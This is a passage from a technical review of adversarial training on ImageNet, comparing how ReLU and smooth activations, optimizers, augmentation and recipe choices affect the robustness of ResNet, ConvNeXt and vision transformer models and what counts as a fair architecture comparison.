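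The unmatched parts of the recipes could have hidden a real advantage of the transformer if the CNN recipe suited adversarial training better than the DeiT recipe did. There is some evidence for this. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with only basic augmentation, ten times the usual weight decay and a perturbation budget that grew over the first ten epochs. This model reached 37.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on the RobustBench images, 1.3 points above the DeiT-S that tied with ResNet-50.

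Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SiLU, another smooth activation function. It kept 42.3% accuracy under PGD-200, two percentage points more than the GELU network kept under PGD-100. The two groups' ReLU networks differed by less than one point. So 35.5% was not the limit for either architecture. The matched experiment is good evidence that a network of this size can reach that level without attention, but weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference.

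### Recipe or architecture?

If a training recipe is everything about training except the architecture, an activation function belongs to the architecture, because it is part of the calculation that turns an image into scores. Replacing GELU with ReLU in a trained network would change its answers, whereas the optimizer plays no part once training is over. Xie and colleagues present their replacement of ReLU as a change to the architecture. Bai and colleagues instead count GELU among the transformers' training recipes.

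Their choice is easier to defend if the question is whether attention makes a network more robust. Such a test should use the same activation function in both networks, because GELU has no necessary connection with attention. ConvNeXt, a pure CNN, uses it too. But someone choosing between the two networks in their original forms would get a different answer, because the original ResNet-50 was nine points less robust than DeiT-S after one-step adversarial training.

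### Why a smooth activation may help

The two activation functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The functions differ most in their derivatives near zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}'(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0 \\ 1 & x > 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x),$$

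where $\varphi$ is the normal bell curve.

| Input | Slope of ReLU | Slope of GELU |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 |

When the input to a unit moves from −0.01 to 0.01, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's barely changes. Xie and colleagues argue that this jump harms adversarial training in two ways, because the training uses gradients twice.

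One use of the gradient is to construct the attack. Suppose a unit receives an input of −0.05. With ReLU, its slope is 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient and does not affect the direction the attacker chooses. If the step then raises the unit's input by 0.3, the unit switches on and outputs 0.25, an effect the gradient did not include. With GELU, the slope at −0.05 is 0.46, so the gradient already includes the unit. PGD-100 can correct a bad direction at its next step, but PGD-1 takes only one step. A ReLU network may therefore be trained on weaker attacks and learn to resist only those.

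Adversarial training also uses gradients to update the weights. If slopes change abruptly, the gradient at the current weights is a poor predictor of the loss after the update.

Xie and colleagues tested the two effects separately. They trained ResNet-50 in almost the same way as the ResNet in the later comparison with DeiT-S, which shares two of their authors: 100 epochs, SGD, step decay and PGD-1 at 4/255. The network always computed its outputs with ReLU. But in some runs the program calculated gradients as though the activation were Parametric Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU:

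$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| in the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| in the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Both effects appeared, and the one on weight updates was larger. The smooth slope strengthened the one-step attack, but only slightly once a network had some robustness. Accuracy under the attack fell from 16.9% to 12.9% for a network with standard training, but only from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. Using the smooth slope in the weight updates reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the network also fitted its training data better.

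All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU ResNet-50s, so the 3.9-point gain comes from the recipe even under the strict definition. Using Parametric Softplus for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. For this activation, about two thirds of the benefit came from better gradients during training and one third from the change to the network itself.

Other smooth activation functions did better. SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by a sigmoid, reached 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy. A ReLU ResNet-152, with three times as many layers, reached 39.4% robust accuracy. Changing the activation helped more than tripling the depth, so a comparison matched only on size could be badly misleading.

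Unlike ReLU, smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU also give small negative outputs for negative inputs, which could have caused the improvement. To check, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and curves gradually upward for positive ones. It reached 40.3%, so most of the gain does not depend on negative outputs.

They also added a corner to a smooth activation function, ELU, which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x-1)$ for negative ones. Its slope is $\alpha$ just below zero and 1 just above. At $\alpha = 1$ the slopes match, and the network's robust accuracy was 41.1%. As $\alpha$ rose to 2, robust accuracy fell steadily to 33.2%. CELU, a version whose slopes match for every $\alpha$, lost only 0.5 points over the same range. At $\alpha = 2$ the slope of ELU jumps by 1, as much as that of ReLU, and the ELU and ReLU networks were almost equally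 robust. This is the most convincing of the controls because robust accuracy falls further as the jump in slope grows.

A smooth activation function might instead have made the final test attack fail, so that the network looked more robust than it was. Xie and colleagues found no sign of this in the SiLU network. Its accuracy leveled off as the attack grew longer, falling from 43.7% with 10 steps to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, and it dropped to zero at a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used only PGD for their ImageNet tests, but the later AutoAttack results for GELU largely fill that gap.

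However, smoothness does not always help. Xie and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Under AutoAttack, GELU gained only 0.7 points over ReLU. SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did markedly worse than ReLU, and its training error was 4.1 points higher. They suspected that their settings did not suit SiLU.

### Did one-step training hold ReLU back?

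If ReLU reduces robustness mainly by weakening one-step attacks during training, a stronger training attack should recover much of the loss. The nine-point gap between the two ResNets would then be due more to PGD-1 than to ReLU, and ReLU CNNs would be less fragile than the experiment suggests. The tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S would remain, because both networks used GELU and one-step training.

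Xie and colleagues tried to make the ReLU network more robust by training it with two attack steps instead of one, but robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

Results from networks trained with three-step attacks suggest a larger effect. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU ResNet-50s this way under several budgets, and later papers tested these networks with AutoAttack. Debenedetti and colleagues trained GELU versions for two of those budgets, using Bai and colleagues' set-up.

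| Norm and budget | ReLU ResNet-50 | GELU ResNet-50, one step |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 26.41% (one step) | 35.51% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 33.18% (three steps) | 35.54% |
| $\ell_2$, 3 | 34.84% (three steps) | 35.60% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 19.72% (three steps) | 17.14% |

With three steps, the ReLU network trails by 2.4 points at 4/255 instead of 9.1. In $\ell_2$ training the gap is 0.8 points, although the GELU network has 3.3 points more clean accuracy. Under attack, the ReLU network still correctly classifies 55% of the images it gets right without an attack, and the GELU network 54%. At 8/255 the ReLU network is ahead.

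The reversal at 8/255 is a reason to be cautious about one-step training in general. Debenedetti and colleagues had first reproduced the GELU result at 4/255, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause. When they used one-step training at 8/255 on XCiT, a transformer whose attention relates features instead of patches, they ran into label leaking, in which a network learns to recognize the correct class from the perturbation itself. They switched to two steps. The GELU ResNet-50 may have had a similar problem.

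However, these pairs differ in more than activation and number of steps. Salman and colleagues used a batch size of 512, trained for 90 epochs and set each attack step to two thirds of the budget. They reported 63.9% clean accuracy for their network at 4/255, but Singh and colleagues list it with 65.9% and 100 epochs, so its clean accuracy and training length are uncertain. The two scores for 4/255 in the top row come from all 50,000 test images, while the two below come from the 5,000 on RobustBench.

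It would also be surprising if two extra steps added almost seven points when one added only 0.6, so some of the gain probably has another cause. The number of steps may matter less for smooth networks. Singh and colleagues trained a slightly modified ConvNeXt, starting from weights that already classified clean images well, and got 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. In a longer run, a third step raised the result from 49.5% to 50.2%.

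Training with more steps might help the transformer too, in which case it would be unfair to compare a three-step ReLU network with a one-step DeiT-S. Singh and colleagues list a ViT-S trained with three steps at 39.2%, six points above the three-step ReLU ResNet-50. The two networks came from different groups that used different recipes, so this six-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of architecture any better than the original nine-point gap did.

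GELU does not make one-step attacks fully effective either. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how close a short attack comes to a long one with

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}},$$

where $L_k$ is the model's loss after an attack of $k$ steps. If one step reaches a loss of 3 and 200 steps reach 4, then $d_1$ is −0.25. Throughout training, one-step attacks came closer to full strength against XCiT and ConvNeXt than against the GELU ResNet-50. The ResNet that tied with DeiT-S was therefore probably still training on rather weak attacks, and might have gained from stronger ones.

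A clean test would train ReLU and GELU versions of ResNet-50 with single-step and multi-step attacks, and change nothing else. None of these studies did this on ImageNet. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) ran the multi-step half of this test on small images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and tested it with PGD-20.

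| Activation | CIFAR-10, best checkpoint | CIFAR-10, end of training | CIFAR-100, best checkpoint | CIFAR-100, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 51.06% | 49.25% | 25.91% | 18.81% |
| GELU | 50.15% | 49.31% | 26.33% | 21.56% |
| SiLU | 49.41% | 48.91% | 25.82% | 24.29% |

The ReLU network was about as robust as the others at its best checkpoint (the weights that did best on held-out images during training), but it lost more robustness as training continued, especially on CIFAR-100. Singla and colleagues attribute this to the activation's curvature, or how fast its slope changes, rather than to smoothness as such. LeakyReLU has a corner at zero and a positive slope below it, and it prevented the late decline when its slopes on either side of zero were close enough. A smooth function with high curvature did worse than ReLU.

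ELU's steady decline on ImageNet fits this account as well as it fits the smoothness explanation, because a larger corner is also a larger change of slope. But overfitting is unlikely to explain the ImageNet gap on its own. On CIFAR-10, the network fit its training data less closely with GELU, ending training with 65% robust accuracy on the training images, compared with 82% with ReLU. On ImageNet, however, smooth slopes in the weight updates lowered the training loss. The ten-step results support the suspicion about PGD-1, at least on small images, because GELU had no clear advantage at the best checkpoint when the training attack was strong.

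## Can both architectures be trained with the same recipe?

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied in robustness after adversarial training, but they were trained with different recipes. Bai and colleagues had tried to bring the recipes closer by giving each network the other's optimizer and augmentation. Most of these runs failed, and later studies found ways around some of the failures.

### Swapping the recipes

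All runs used PGD-1 at 4/255 as the training attack. In a collapsed run, the network learns almost nothing useful and ends with little or no robust accuracy.

| Network | Optimizer and augmentation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | AdamW, heavy augmentation at full strength from the start | collapsed, about 4% under PGD-5 |
| DeiT-S | AdamW, heavy augmentation at rising strength over ten epochs | about 44% under PGD-5, 40.3% under PGD-100 |
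| DeiT-S | SGD with step decay, no heavy augmentation | 31.9% under PGD-100 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | SGD with step decay, no heavy augmentation | 44.0% under PGD-5, 40.3% under PGD-100 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW | collapsed |
| ResNet-50 | heavy augmentation | very unstable, sometimes collapsed |

The shortened DeiT recipe failed even on DeiT-S, the network it was meant for. Bai and colleagues got it to work by gradually strengthening the augmentation, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion level from 1 to 9.

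DeiT-S did not collapse under the CNN recipe, but it lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of accuracy under PGD-100. This run is the closest the study comes to a shared recipe, since DeiT-S and the GELU version of ResNet-50 were both trained with SGD, step decay and no heavy augmentation. Under PGD-100, the GELU ResNet-50 reached 40.3% and DeiT-S 31.9%. With ReLU, ResNet-50 scored 32.3%, about the same as DeiT-S. The well-known tie between DeiT-S and the GELU ResNet-50 therefore depends on training DeiT-S with most of its own recipe.

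Under standard training, ResNet-50 also works with the transformer's recipe. Bai and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a cosine schedule and all three heavy augmentations, and it reached 76.3% clean accuracy, against 76.9% with its usual recipe. Replacing SGD with AdamW under the same cosine schedule lowered accuracy by one point. The collapses therefore come from combining these settings with adversarial training.

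### Why the runs failed

Bai and colleagues attribute the collapse of DeiT-S to over-regularization. Heavy augmentation and adversarial training both make the training images harder to fit. When the two are combined, a training image might be a rotated, recoloured blend of a dog and a truck, which the attack then makes even harder to classify. A network that cannot fit such images learns very little. Bai and colleagues give the same explanation for the instability of ResNet-50 with heavy augmentation.

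They explain the weak result of DeiT-S with the CNN recipe in two ways. One is that the transformer overfits without heavy augmentation. The other is that SGD does not suit it, because the gradients in its attention layers are very uneven in size. If $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, the basic steps of the two optimizers, leaving out momentum in SGD and weight decay in both, are

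$$\text{SGD: } \Delta w_i = -\eta\, g_i, \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } \Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+c}.$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient, $v_i$ a running average of its square, and $c$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, while AdamW moves both by about $\eta$. With SGD, a learning rate that suits one part of a transformer may be far too small or too large for another.

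However, SGD can work well for transformers in adversarial training. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), Mo, Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B and Swin-B with PGD-10 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tried two learning rate schedules with each optimizer. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for the better schedule in each case.

| Network and data | SGD | AdamW |
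|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| ViT-B, Imagenette | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| Swin-B, Imagenette | 74.6% | 72.4% |

These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so the hardest part of training may have been over before SGD was used. The results therefore do not show that SGD would work for a transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, as in the 2021 experiment, but they do show that uneven attention gradients alone do not rule it out. The first layer may also matter. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the layer that turns patches into tokens with a few convolutional layers made standard training less sensitive to the choice of optimizer.

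Mo and colleagues also found a cause of collapse that does not involve heavy augmentation. At the very beginning of adversarial training, the gradients of their transformers became extremely large. The remedy was gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient vector $g$ whenever its length exceeds 1:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\|g\|_2}\right).$$

Without clipping, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. With clipping, DeiT-S reached 47.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on Imagenette. Swin-B trained either way and gained at most one point from clipping, and CNNs hardly changed. These runs used only basic cropping and flipping, so heavy augmentation cannot have caused the collapses by over-regularizing the models.

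Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation at full strength from the start, as in the 2021 run that collapsed, but their model reached 32.7% under AutoAttack. They suspect that a longer learning rate warm-up made the difference. Their learning rate rose from almost zero over ten epochs instead of five, which kept the early updates small. If they are right, the 2021 collapse came from unstable early training rather than a basic conflict between DeiT-S and heavy augmentation. Augmentation still mattered once training was stable, since DeiT-S scored 2.8 points higher when Bai and colleagues strengthened the augmentation gradually.

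### A recipe designed for adversarial training

Debenedetti and colleagues then searched for a recipe better suited to adversarial training. To save computation, they tested the options on 100 ImageNet classes with XCiT-N12, a transformer of only 3 million parameters, and measured robust accuracy with the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. They settled on three changes to the DeiT recipe:

- **Epsilon warm-up.** The training budget grows in a straight line at the start. In epoch $t$ of a ten-epoch warm-up it is $\epsilon_t = \frac{4}{255}\cdot\min(1, t/10)$. On the 100 classes, a 20-epoch warm-up raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%. They shortened it to ten epochs for the full dataset, which has about ten times as many images per epoch.
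- **Basic augmentation only.** They tried all sixteen combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing. Using none of them gave 39.2% robust accuracy, and using all four gave 35.4%. Clean accuracy was also about ten points higher without them. CutMix did the most damage on its own, lowering robust accuracy to 36.3%, although it had been the best protection against texture patches under standard training.
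- **Weight decay of 0.5.** This is ten times the DeiT value. It gave 42.0%, while the other six values they tried gave between 38.7% and 40.9%.

They then added the changes one at a time on the full ImageNet-1k dataset, using XCiT-S12, which at 26 million parameters is close in size to ResNet-50.

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
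| with epsilon warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| and basic augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| and weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Dropping heavy augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained, but the split might differ if they had made the changes in another order. For example, they suggest that strong weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularization lost by dropping the augmentation. If so, it might have helped less while the augmentation was still there.

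Over-regularization alone does not explain well why clean accuracy hardly moved in these runs. A network that cannot fit its training images should do worse on clean images too, as XCiT-N12 did on the 100 classes. Heavy augmentation may have hurt robustness partly because the network was trained on attacks that were too weak. Debenedetti and colleagues compared short and long attacks on XCiT-S12. Under the heavy recipe, even with epsilon warm-up, the short attacks were extremely weak relative to the long ones, and weaker than they were on ResNet-50. Under the new recipe, they came much closer to the strength of the long ones. Training with the heavy recipe and more attack steps would help separate the two explanations.

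Next, they applied the heavy and light recipes to other architectures. These were the two transformers, ConvNeXt-T (a small version of the CNN ConvNeXt), and PoolFormer-M12, which is built like a transformer but averages neighbouring tokens instead of using attention.

| Network | AutoAttack, heavy recipe | AutoAttack, light recipe | Clean accuracy after standard training, heavy recipe | Clean accuracy after standard training, light recipe |
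|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% (collapsed) | 44.44% | 79.87% | 77.70% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 76.84% | 75.74% |

The light recipe improved all four networks under adversarial training and made all four slightly worse under standard training. A recipe that works well in standard training is therefore a poor default for adversarial training. PoolFormer-M12 gained the least under adversarial training, and it did not use the full light recipe. Its training collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues left the weight decay at 0.05.

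Training and testing with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 gave a similar pattern. DeiT-S rose from 31.1% to 36.2% and XCiT-S12 from 29.4% to 39.9%, while ConvNeXt-T, which had collapsed, reached 41.4%.

ConvNeXt-T is the most important case for a matched comparison. It collapsed under heavy augmentation, with or without budget warmup, but was the most robust of the four models under the light recipe. It also trained successfully with AdamW, so ResNet-50's collapse with AdamW does not reflect a general weakness of CNNs. A single recipe can evidently train both a CNN and a transformer to useful robustness.

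But light augmentation is not always necessary. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ViT-B/16 with heavy augmentation and a two-step attack at 4/255, and it kept 54.2% accuracy against AutoAttack combined with a further attack. Debenedetti and colleagues' largest model, an XCiT with 104 million parameters, reached 47.6% under AutoAttack with the light recipe. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that large models still benefit from heavy augmentation. However, they compared two different architectures, so their result shows that heavy augmentation is compatible with high robustness but not that it caused the improvement.

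Other results also suggest that the best augmentation depends on the rest of the set-up. Mo and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix helped a pretrained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment hurt it. Singh and colleagues later got heavy augmentation to work by starting from weights already trained on clean images.

### Is collapse mainly a transformer problem?

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a survey of how transformers fail, describes vision transformers as more fragile than CNNs in adversarial training. Based on experiments by Bai and colleagues, Mondal and Jagtap write that transformers often need careful warm-up and augmentation to avoid collapse, "an issue less common in CNNs".

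Those experiments only partly support the claim. DeiT-S did collapse with its own recipe, while ResNet-50 trained smoothly with its own. But the usual CNN recipe contains neither AdamW nor heavy augmentation, and ResNet-50 had problems training when Bai and colleagues added either one. In later runs by Debenedetti and colleagues, the heavy recipe worked for DeiT-S and XCiT-S12 but failed for ConvNeXt-T, under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ training.

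The best evidence for the claim comes from Mo and colleagues, who could not train ViT-B and DeiT-S without gradient clipping, which CNNs did not need. Swin-B also collapsed on both of their datasets when they combined AdamW with step decay. These runs support only the narrower claim that CNNs collapse less often when each architecture uses its customary recipe, not that CNNs are more stable under the same recipe. The reported failures are also too few to establish how common collapse is in either family.

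Theory offers one reason why adversarial training might be especially hard on attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. Each image consists of $M$ tokens, of which one carries the signal $\mu$ that identifies the class and the others are random noise. If $a_{lj}$ is the attention weight that token $l$ gives to token $j$, the output is

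$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{lj}\, x_j^\top W_V w_O,$$

where $x_j$ is token $j$, $W_V$ is the learned value matrix and $w_O$ is the fixed output vector. The result depends on how the budget per token, $\tau$, compares with the length of the signal, $\|\mu\|_2$.

When $\tau$ is below roughly $\|\mu\|_2/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key, attention can learn to favour the signal token, much as in standard training. At larger budgets up to about $\|\mu\|_2$, the perturbations cancel the updates to attention. Every $a_{lj}$ then stays close to its starting value of $1/M$, and the output reduces to

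$$f(X) \approx \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_j\right)^{\!\top} W_V w_O.$$

This is a linear classifier applied to the average token. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal and about $M$ times as many training steps. Once $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|_2$, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

This result suggests that epsilon warm-up might help a transformer because a small budget at the start could let attention find the signal before the perturbations become large enough to hide it. The theorem covers a constant budget, so this is an extrapolation. The theory also does little to explain the particular failures in the recipe swaps, since it assumes plain gradient descent on the whole training set, without AdamW, MixUp or CutMix. The only augmentation it discusses is added noise, which creates more training examples but weakens the signal relative to the noise.

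The theory also concerns networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Adversarial training on ImageNet is far from that point, since the ResNet-50s of Xie and colleagues still had a training loss of about 2.6 or more. The experiments in the 2026 paper include no CNN trained in the same way, so they cannot show that attention is at a disadvantage.

### Three standards of fairness

With the light recipe, DeiT-S reached 37.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.4 points more than the GELU ResNet-50 from 2021. This gap doesn't show that the transformer is more robust, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained ResNet-50 only with Bai and colleagues' set-up, not with the light recipe.

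They also present the 2021 ResNet-50 as evidence that the "canonical" recipe largely succeeds for CNNs in adversarial training. This is misleading because elsewhere in their paper "canonical" means the DeiT recipe with heavy augmentation, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this ResNet-50 was trained without it.

It is unknown how much ResNet-50 would gain from the light recipe. It already used basic augmentation, the change that improved XCiT-S12 most, so it could not gain from that again. Stronger weight decay might still help. XCiT-S12 gained 3.0 points from it, which is more than DeiT-S's 2.4-point lead. But the light recipe uses AdamW, and ResNet-50 had collapsed when trained with it. Epsilon warm-up may or may not prevent that.

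Whether the comparison is fair depends on what it is supposed to find out. Let $R_A(r)$ be the robust accuracy that architecture $A$ reaches with recipe $r$. Under the standard of identical settings, the experimenter compares $A$ with $B$ using the same recipe for both:

$$R_A(r) - R_B(r).$$

This answers the question of what happens if someone changes the architecture and nothing else. The answer applies only to that recipe, and it can reverse with another one:

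| Shared recipe | CNN | DeiT-S | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, step decay, no heavy augmentation | 40.3% (ResNet-50 with GELU) | 31.9% | PGD-100 |
| AdamW, heavy augmentation | collapsed (ConvNeXt-T) | 32.7% | AutoAttack |
| AdamW, light recipe | 44.4% (ConvNeXt-T) | 37.9% | AutoAttack |

A second standard is separate tuning with equal effort. The experimenter tries the same number of recipes on each architecture and compares the best results:

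$$\max_{r \in S_A} R_A(r) - \max_{r \in S_B} R_B(r), \qquad |S_A| = |S_B|,$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of recipes tried. This answers the question of which architecture a developer could make more robust with a given amount of experimentation. Equal effort matters because the best of thirty attempts will usually beat the best of two, even if the architectures are equally good.

The comparison that put DeiT-S ahead of ResNet-50 does not meet this standard, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained thirty-two models to find a transformer recipe and did no comparable search for ResNet-50. They also left a tailored recipe for ConvNeXt to future work. Mo and colleagues likewise trained transformers with the recipe they had just developed and CNNs with the default one. Bai and colleagues, who found a tie in 2021, came closer to the standard because they tried changes to both recipes,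 but they did not search either one systematically.

Equal compute is the standard for someone with a fixed budget who wants as much robustness as possible. Each attack step costs about as much as a weight update, so the cost of adversarial training is roughly proportional to

$$F \times E \times (k+1),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations needed to process one image, $E$ the number of epochs and $k$ the number of attack steps. DeiT-S needs 4.61 billion operations per image and ResNet-50 needs 4.11 billion. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and Bai and colleagues for 100, both with one attack step. The DeiT-S that took the lead therefore used about 23% more computation than the ResNet-50 it beat. That could account for part of the 2.4 points, although doubling the epochs did not make the ReLU ResNet-50 of Xie and colleagues more robust.

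Operation counts predict training time only roughly. On the same group of 64 processor cores, the 104-million-parameter XCiT took twice as long to train as XCiT-S12, although it needs 3.9 times as many operations per image. Equal compute can also mean equal operations per image when the finished network is in use, in which case the number of training epochs and attack steps doesn't matter. By that measure, XCiT-S12 does better than an older CNN, the wide ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues, scoring 41.8% to the CNN's 38.1% with less than half as many operations per image. But this comparison again sets a transformer with a newly tuned recipe against a CNN with an older one.

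## Which architecture wins under a modern shared recipe?

With the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T beat DeiT-S by 6.5 points. However, Debenedetti and colleagues had developed that recipe on XCiT and applied it unchanged to the other two networks. Singh and colleagues put ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S (their name for DeiT-S) through the same series of recipe changes and measured both after each one, so their results show the gap under four shared recipes.

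ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S need almost the same computation per image (4.5 and 4.6 billion operations), but ConvNeXt-T has more parameters (28.6 million against 22.1 million). All runs used ImageNet-1k, AdamW, a peak learning rate of 0.001, cosine decay and a weight decay of 0.05. The training attack was two steps of AutoAttack's adaptive-step-size version of PGD at 4/255. In this section, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

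### The gap at each step

The recipe grew in four steps, each of which kept the changes before it:

1. **Random initialization.** Both networks started from random weights and had 50 epochs of adversarial training, with random crops as the only augmentation.
2. **Clean pretraining.** Adversarial training started from publicly released weights that had already been through full standard training on ImageNet-1k. This adds no new images. It lowers the loss at the start of adversarial training, when runs are most likely to fail.
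3. **Heavy augmentation.** This meant RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing, at full strength from the beginning.
4. **Longer training.** Adversarial training ran for 300 epochs instead of 50.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Lead of ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 37.1% | 31.8% | 5.3 points |
| with clean pretraining | 41.6% | 39.1% | 2.5 points |
| and heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 points |
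| and 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 points |

ConvNeXt-T beat ViT-S in every comparison, but its lead varied almost threefold because the two networks benefited from different steps. Clean pretraining added 7.3 points to ViT-S and 4.5 to ConvNeXt-T. Heavy augmentation added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing to ViT-S. The longer run then added 4.8 points to ViT-S and 2.1 to ConvNeXt-T. In total, each network gained about 12 points, more than any gap between them.

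Singh and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that heavy augmentation makes the training images harder to learn, and that networks like ViT-S need more epochs to benefit from the augmentation. This is plausible but untested, because they did not train either network for 300 epochs with random crops alone. ViT-S may have gained its 4.8 points from longer training alone.

The order of the steps also mattered. Training a ConvNeXt from random initial weights with heavy augmentation failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. Clean pretraining made the third step possible for the CNN.

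### With a convolutional stem

A convolutional stem is a short stack of small, overlapping filters that shrinks the image gradually. It replaces the single layer that cuts the image into separate patches. The stem for ViT-S had four convolutional layers. ConvNeXt-T needed only two because it normally starts with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, compared with 16 × 16 for ViT-S. The stem increased the computation per image by 8.1% for ViT-S and 2.9% for ConvNeXt-T.

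| Recipe, both networks with a convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 37.6% | 34.4% | ConvNeXt-T by 3.2 points |
| with clean pretraining | 42.2% | 44.3% | ViT-S by 2.1 points |
| and heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | ConvNeXt-T by 3.5 points |
| and 300 epochs | 49.5% | 48.1% | ConvNeXt-T by 1.4 points |

The winner changed twice in this series. At the end, ConvNeXt-T led by 1.4 points, less than a third of its lead without the stem. In the final recipe, the stem added 4.1 points for ViT-S and 0.9 for ConvNeXt-T. The two networks had almost equal clean accuracy (72.7% and 72.5%).

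Some of that could have come from extra training. No released weights existed for the versions with a stem, so Singh and colleagues attached a random stem to the released network and gave the whole thing further standard training, 100 epochs in the case of the small models. Only then did adversarial training begin. They also ran versions that skipped this extra phase, using heavy augmentation and 50 epochs:

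| Network | No stem | Stem, no extra clean training | Stem, with extra clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.2% | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% | 46.2% | 47.5% |

Most of ViT-S's improvement came from the stem. ConvNeXt-T improved only after the extra clean training, so the stem may not improve its robustness at this budget.

ViT-S with four convolutional layers in front of its attention blocks is no longer a pure transformer, so the 1.4-point gap applies to networks built mainly from attention. The 4.6-point gap applies to the original ViT-S.

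### How an identical recipe can favour one side

Singh and colleagues also tried an intermediate level of augmentation, the random crops, flips and colour changes that Debenedetti and colleagues had used. Both networks had the stem, started from clean weights and trained for 50 epochs.

| Shared augmentation | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 42.2% | 44.3% | ViT-S by 2.1 points |
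| Crops, flips and colour changes | 45.3% | 43.6% | ConvNeXt-T by 1.7 points |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% | ConvNeXt-T by 3.5 points |

Each row is a matched comparison in the sense that both models were trained with identical settings, but the winner depends on the row. ViT-S's score hardly changed with the augmentation, while ConvNeXt-T's rose 5.3 points between the top row and the bottom one. Anyone who tested only random crops would have concluded that the transformer is more robust.

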